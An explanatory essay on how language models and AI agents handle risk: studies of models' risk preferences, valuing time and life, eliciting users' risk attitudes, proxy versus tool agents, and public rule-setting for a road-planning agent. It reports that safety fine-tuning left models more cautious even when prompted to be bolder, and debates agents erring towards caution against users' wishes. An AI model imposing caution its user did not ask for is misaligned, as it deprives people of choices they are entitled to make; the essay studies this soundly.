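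Advice is a more realistic test than tokens. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) collected real dilemmas from 254 people, such as whether to pay for retraining in a new career. They asked 29 models for advice on these dilemmas, and gave both the people and the models a questionnaire about how likely they were to do risky things. Models that gave bolder answers to the questionnaire tended to give riskier advice. The models' choices between lotteries did not predict their advice, partly because many models treated small bets as maths problems. Five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, roughly followed the same pattern.

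An adviser who knew people's risk tolerance would presumably give bolder advice to bolder people. Fish and colleagues found that the dilemma writer's questionnaire score had no detectable effect on the models' advice. The estimated effect was 0.032 for the writer's score and 0.051 for the model's. Only the second was statistically significant, but the two estimates are too close, given their uncertainty, to show that the writer's attitude matters less than the model's. The models also saw only the written dilemma, which may have given few clues about how cautious its writer was.

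### Particular people and groups

Abdel Haq and colleagues found that giving GPT-5.4 more information about each respondent did not make its choices match people's meaningfully better overall. The information covered age, gender, marital status, number of children, and answers to eight questions about attitudes to risk, money, a long life and similar matters. It changed many of GPT-5.4's choices, but the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned.

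A model given a description of a person may respond with a stereotype. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that models gave reasonable answers for different personas (descriptions of fictional people) in simple tasks but did worse in more complex ones. In an earlier version, Liu and colleagues asked two small models to classify 400 personas by attitude to risk. Llama 3 8B labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men.

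Earlier research also finds that women are more cautious on average, and the researchers counted this agreement as a success. But a difference in averages does not justify putting nearly every woman in one category. When the same models chose between gambles and sure amounts on behalf of the personas, the differences between men and women disappeared. Another language model had invented all 400 personas, so the researchers could not compare either set of answers with a real person's risk tolerance.

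Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had human figures for comparison, from an earlier study of hotel guests in Hong Kong. They asked three models to choose rooms for a traveller and inferred what each would pay for different features:

| Feature | Hotel guests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$771 | HK$264 | HK$116 | HK$511 |
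| Access to the hotel club | HK$437 | HK$849 | HK$1,349 | HK$1,874 |
| Free cancellation | HK$122 | HK$439 | HK$712 | HK$1,616 |

The models correctly valued every feature positively, but they got the amounts wrong. The length of a feature's description may explain some of the error. When the researchers removed a mention of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A model that puts a monetary value on danger might similarly react to how many words a prompt uses to describe the injury.

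Personas had a much larger effect. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company would pay for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable, Gemini's choices implied a value of HK$92,562 for club access. The most expensive room cost only HK$3,200, so price had almost no effect on its choices. For a student on a tight budget, it always chose the cheaper room. In the study of real guests, business travellers valued the club at HK$513 and leisure travellers at HK$411. Gemini responded sensibly to the prompts but greatly exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

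*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found a similar pattern in a game about an AI development race. The most and least risk-accepting groups of people differed by only about five percentage points in how often they made unsafe moves, whereas changing the attitude to risk assigned to a model could have a large effect on how often it made them. The paper interprets an assigned attitude as a strong instruction rather than the equivalent of a stable human attitude.

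Asking many models the same question may not reveal the range of risk attitudes in a society. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave people and models identical tasks and found that the models clustered in a narrow part of the human range. A model that always gave the average payment a town's residents wanted for accepting a risk would not show how many of them wanted more.

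The road-planning agent also needs a value for drivers' time, and the evidence on whether language models match human values here is mixed. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) found that GPT-4o's overall value of travel time was close to human estimates, but resembled the values of richer people more than those of poorer ones. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked five models how much people in different countries should receive for waiting. The answers differed substantially between models, but all five tended to give people in Asia and South America less than their countries' GDP would predict. The paper does not treat the GDP-based prediction as correct, so the pattern could reflect a bias or real differences that GDP leaves out.

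### What training and prompts change

A model's attitude to risk also depends on how its developers train it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models on tasks such as deciding how much of $10 to bet on a gamble with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Some models consistently bet everything, and others bet little or nothing. The researchers then fine-tuned several models to be more harmless, helpful and honest, which made them more cautious. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2–8%, and the extra caution remained when the researchers prompted the model to be bolder.

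The same training affected predictions about other people's decisions. Ouyang and colleagues had models forecast companies' investment from earnings call transcripts. Moderate training sometimes made the forecasts more accurate, but heavily trained models systematically predicted too little investment. Such training could also lead a model to underestimate how much risk a society accepts, even if the text it learned from was representative.

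Prompts can substantially change a model's general attitude to risk. In Wang, Li and Chen (2025), *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 on a standard questionnaire about financial risk tolerance. A bold prompt raised the score to 44.6 and a cautious one lowered it to 15.9. Giving a model a precise attitude was harder. The researchers used each of several utility functions to generate choices between lotteries and put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt as examples, but the models did not learn to make choices consistent with that function.

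Fine-tuning worked much better. The most successful method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The resulting models matched the target choices in about 85–98% of new cases. But the method only reproduces the attitude in its training examples. In the earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues took the training labels from the classification that had put nearly all the women in one category, so the training would have taught the model to act on the same stereotype.

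Wang and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned models a broader questionnaire and found that the training had changed answers about financial risks most and answers about health and safety relatively little. Nearly all the training examples had been lotteries for money. To teach a model how a society weighs time or money against danger on the road, a developer would probably need examples of people making that trade-off.

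## What can a system do when behaviour leaves the answer open?

An AI system that can't infer someone's attitude to risk from her past choices can offer her new ones. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) gives a method for selecting them. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate attitudes. It designs a situation, observes what the person does, lowers its confidence in the candidates that would have led to a different choice, and uses its updated confidence to design the next situation.

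The design matters because people with different attitudes to risk make the same choices in many situations. The two workers described earlier both want $1,000 to take a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, although one is risk-neutral and the other judges a job by its worst 5% of outcomes. They would respond the same way to any ordinary job offer. But if a researcher asked whether they would accept a 10% risk of death for $750,000, the risk-neutral worker would refuse and the other would accept.

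Cheng and colleagues prove that such a situation exists for any two candidates of the type they consider, if at least three outcomes differ in how bad they are. If the only outcomes are living and dying, everyone picks the option with the lower chance of death, however cautious they are. Even random questions eventually identify the right candidate, but in a simulation with 36 candidates this took up to 5,000 rounds, while well-chosen questions took far fewer. The simulated people never made a mistake, and a real customer of an automated financial adviser would not answer hundreds of questions.

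Suppose the candidates are VSLs of $5 million, $10 million and $20 million. People with these values would want at least $500, $1,000 and $2,000 respectively to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. An offer of $300 wouldn't distinguish between them, since all of them would refuse it. Offers of $700 and $1,500 would tell the three apart.

Now suppose the woman's VSL is actually $13 million, which is not on the list. She refuses $700 and accepts $1,500, so the learner concludes that her VSL is $10 million. If it then offers $1,200, she refuses, and no candidate fits all three answers. A learner that eliminated every candidate inconsistent with an answer would have none left, which would at least show that something was wrong. The method of Cheng and colleagues instead weights each candidate by how much the person's answers would have cost someone with that attitude. Refusing $1,200 would cost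 someone with a VSL of $10 million only $200, so that candidate still ranks highest. This makes the method more tolerant of mistaken answers, but it can also hide the fact that the true value is missing from the list. When the researchers left the true attitude out of their simulations, the learner accepted the nearest candidate as the true one.

In later work, Lazzati and Metelli replace the list with every utility function that rises with total reward. This larger set is less likely to leave out the right one, but a few observed choices narrow it down much less.

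### Combining choices with survey answers

A learner can also combine what people do with what they say. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) presents a framework in which each piece of evidence rules out some preferences, and the learner keeps those compatible with all of it. If a worker's choice of job implies a VSL of at most $15 million and his survey answer implies at least $8 million, the remaining range is $8 million to $15 million.

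A statistical model can do something similar by assuming that survey choices and real ones reflect the same trade-off between risk and benefit, but with different amounts of random error. Each source can then make up for a weakness in the other. At real junctions, the longest waits may be at the most dangerous lights, so it is hard to separate a driver's dislike of waiting from his fear of a crash. A survey can vary the wait and the danger independently, while data from real junctions show what he does when he has to bear the consequences.

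Combining them helps only if their errors differ. Suppose a wage study and a survey are equally reliable, each with a standard error s, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The standard error of their average is

s × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If s is $4 million, the standard error of the average is $2.8 million when the errors are unrelated and $4 million when they are perfectly correlated.

Tom, who drives without a seat belt, could easily make the same error when he drives and when he answers a survey. Suppose again that he would pay $10 to avoid one micromort but thinks the belt removes 0.005 micromort per trip instead of 0.05. An analyst who assumes Tom knows the odds would put his value below $2. A survey that doesn't state the odds then asks what he would pay per trip for a comfortable harness that protects him as well as the belt. He says five cents, which seems to imply $1 a micromort.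 This is consistent with the analyst's estimate, but both are well below the $10 he would actually pay.

If the survey had told Tom the true odds, he would have offered 50 cents, which implies $10 a micromort. No single value fits both that answer and his driving. This disagreement would be more useful to the analyst than the earlier agreement because she would know that one of her assumptions was false. She could then ask Tom how much protection he thinks a belt gives.

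### Acting on an unresolved range

Some decisions don't require a single value. Suppose the evidence leaves $5 million, $10 million and $20 million as plausible values for preventing one expected death. A safety measure that costs $3 million per expected death avoided is worth adopting at all three values, and one that costs $30 million is not worth adopting at any of them. A measure that costs $12 million is worth adopting only at the highest value:

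| True value | Loss from adopting the measure | Loss from rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $7 million | None |
| $10 million | $2 million | None |
| $20 million | None | $8 million |

One option is to average the values. With equal weights, the average is about $11.7 million, so the system narrowly rejects the measure. If it gives the highest value a weight of 40% and the others 30% each, the average is $12.5 million and it adopts the measure. The decision therefore depends on the weights, which the system cannot infer from behaviour that fits all three values equally well.

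Caution could favour either choice here. A system designed to put protecting life first would use $20 million and adopt the measure, while one designed to put avoiding waste first would use $5 million and reject it. Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing the action with the smallest possible loss in the worst case. Adopting could lose $7 million and rejecting could lose $8 million, so their rule adopts the measure. In this example, the rule amounts to using a value of $12.5 million, halfway between the extremes, although that value is not on the list. They prove that the estimate with the smallest worst-case loss can be one that the evidence rules out.

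Their rule needs no weights, but its result can change with the highest or lowest value in the range. Adding a fourth value of $2 million, which some corrected wage studies support, would lower the cut-off to $11 million and reverse the decision.

Asking people is better when there is time, and the question can be narrow. The system only needs to know whether they would take a 1 in 10,000 risk for $1,500, because it would reject the measure whether the value is $5 million or $10 million. If they refuse, the value is $20 million and the measure is worth $8 million more than it costs. If the three values are equally likely, a reliable answer is worth up to a third of $8 million, or about $2.7 million per expected death avoided.

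For the road-planning agent, a single lane closure removes only one ten-thousandth of an expected death, so the answer is worth at most about $270, and surveying the public before each closure would cost more than it is worth. Lazzati and Metelli suggest judging whether the evidence is good enough by calculating the worst-case loss that remains after the best available choice. That loss is zero for the $3 million and $30 million measures, so more research into people's preferences would not improve the decision on either one.

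### A proxy or a tool

Whether an agent should follow its user's attitude to risk at all is a separate question. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to build an agent. A proxy represents its user and takes the risks she would take. An off-the-shelf tool carries out tasks for her, but its developer fixes its attitude to risk or keeps it within narrow limits. They compare the tool to an American retirement plan, in which savers choose between conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios but cannot put everything in shares.

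Which is better depends partly on why people care about risk. A financial adviser might stake a cautious client's savings on a wild bet that pays off. If the client is cautious only because she thinks caution is a good way to end up with money, she has lost nothing. If she also minds having her savings put in danger, the adviser has wronged her even though she is richer, and she has reason to want a proxy.

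Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, lean towards the tool, partly because the data for a good proxy are so poor. They advise against fitting a model to choices between hypothetical lotteries, because even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method used to measure it. In a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people were also more cautious when they played for real money than when they imagined doing so. Someone's actual decisions are more relevant, but the software may assume she rejected options she never noticed. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend following up with questions, such as which of two trades she thinks was better.

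Clatterbuck and colleagues have more faith in asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In a German survey of about 22,000 people, the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of respondents' general willingness to take risks. They propose sorting users into five groups by their answers and giving each group a different agent. A travel agent for the most cautious group would get them to the airport six hours before an international flight, and one for the boldest group would allow an hour. The agent could then adjust to its user's feedback about travel without applying it to her investments or health.

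This fits Frey and colleagues' finding that questionnaires predict risky habits better than laboratory games. But a questionnaire score of 5 out of 10 doesn't imply any particular number of hours at the airport. The developer has to supply that number, and users can complain if it is wrong. They would find it much harder to notice that a car's software had set the wrong price for a micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death.

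Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore want developers to test agents with different risk attitudes and publish the results, such as how many flights each agent's users missed and how long they waited. Developers should also set limits, because an agent can endanger other people even when its user is cautious, as when a car speeds because its user dreads being late.

Developers also have to divide responsibility so that people can meet their share of it. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car had alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she was the only party indicted. Investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but the chair of the safety board also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". An agent that asks its user to approve a plan at the last moment would likewise give the user little real control.

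The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that an agent should err on the side of caution when its developer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk. In her example, a carpool driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken would need her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution can deprive people of large gains, and that treating a loss as worse than an equally large missed gain is already a risk-averse judgement. The principle is also hard to apply when each option puts different people at risk. Closing the lane is the cautious choice for the road worker, but it may not be for a driver taking someone to hospital.

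### One choice or thousands

Even a perfect proxy might copy the wrong attitude, because software can make the same decision far more often than any person does. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But the comparison changes if a designer has to choose one policy for many such cases:

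| Number of cases | Saved by the safe policy | Saved on average by the risky policy | Chance that the risky policy saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

Over 100 cases, it would be hard to justify giving up about 50 lives to avoid a 0.04% chance of doing worse. Thoma argues that an agent acting for an individual may need to be risk-averse, whereas one acting for a designer or regulator should be risk-neutral in each case. If so, a system that learned from individuals' choices would have the wrong attitude to risk when acting for a designer, even if it learned without error.

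Thoma assumes that the cases are independent, and the best reply is that they may not be. Suppose the 50% chance reflects doubt about whether a new rescue technique works. If the technique works, the risky policy saves 300 people over 100 cases, and if it doesn't, the policy saves nobody. The chance of doing worse than the safe policy is then 50%, however many cases there are. This matters especially for AI systems, because thousands of copies of the same software may share a faulty sensor or a mistaken estimate. A designer would have to show that the errors were mostly unrelated before using Thoma's argument to dismiss caution.

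Another reply is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and that a designer should not impose one attitude on all of them. Thoma takes this reply seriously. In another of her examples, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Some owners would want it to stay in its lane, to avoid any chance of killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. I doubt that respect for the owners' attitudes could justify 100 extra deaths, especially as the people who die are not the owners.

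Thoma's argument concerns how to treat uncertainty about the number of deaths, not how much delay the road-planning agent should accept to prevent one. Repeating the decision doesn't settle that either. If 10,000 lane closures cost $12 million in drivers' time and prevent one expected death, they are all worthwhile if preventing a death is worth $20 million and all wasteful if it is worth $5 million. The same unknown value applies to every closure, so the errors cannot cancel out. But the agent can also use one answer for all 10,000 closures, which makes a survey of that value worth up to $2.7 million, compared with $270 for a single closure.

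### When the public should set the limit

A traveller can decide for herself how early to arrive at the airport, because she will be the one to wait or miss the flight, but a driver who chooses how close his car may pass to cyclists is deciding largely for other people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Nobody can establish that by observing what the driver, or even the cyclist, chooses, so the people who bear the risk need a say in the rule.

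A public rule may also be justified when people's choices affect each other. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) points out that designers can ask which combination of driving styles is safest for everyone, whereas an individual has to take other cars' behaviour as given. Thoma describes an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that owners who could choose their cars' ethical settings might all pick selfish ones, even though each would prefer everyone's car to be more altruistic. A system that observed only the settings would conclude that people wanted selfish cars. A vote on a common rule could reveal the preference for altruistic cars, which owners could not express through their own settings.

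A public decision is particularly important when a few companies' software makes choices that millions of people used to make separately. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but may have no comparable power over an AI system.

For road works, a city council could hold hearings with road crews, drivers and residents, and then set the value the agent must use for each expected death and the most danger any one worker may face in a year. If behavioural evidence supports a value between $5 million and $20 million, the council can concentrate on measures whose cost per expected death prevented falls within that range. It can use surveys to find out whether workers know the risks, and wage records to check whether they are paid extra for taking them. Traffic data can help predict how many drivers will cut through residential streets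 when a lane closes, which may endanger people who were not at the hearings. After the rule takes effect, the same data can help the council check whether it has reduced injuries.

None of this evidence determines how the council should weigh a worker's safety against a driver's time. The council might reasonably choose $25 million, more than any figure the workers' choices implied, because those workers had few other jobs available. Public procedures can also go wrong, since well-organised drivers may dominate the hearings and officials can change how they value deaths for reasons unrelated to what the public wants. The council should therefore publish the figure and its reasons so that the people who work beside the traffic can challenge them.
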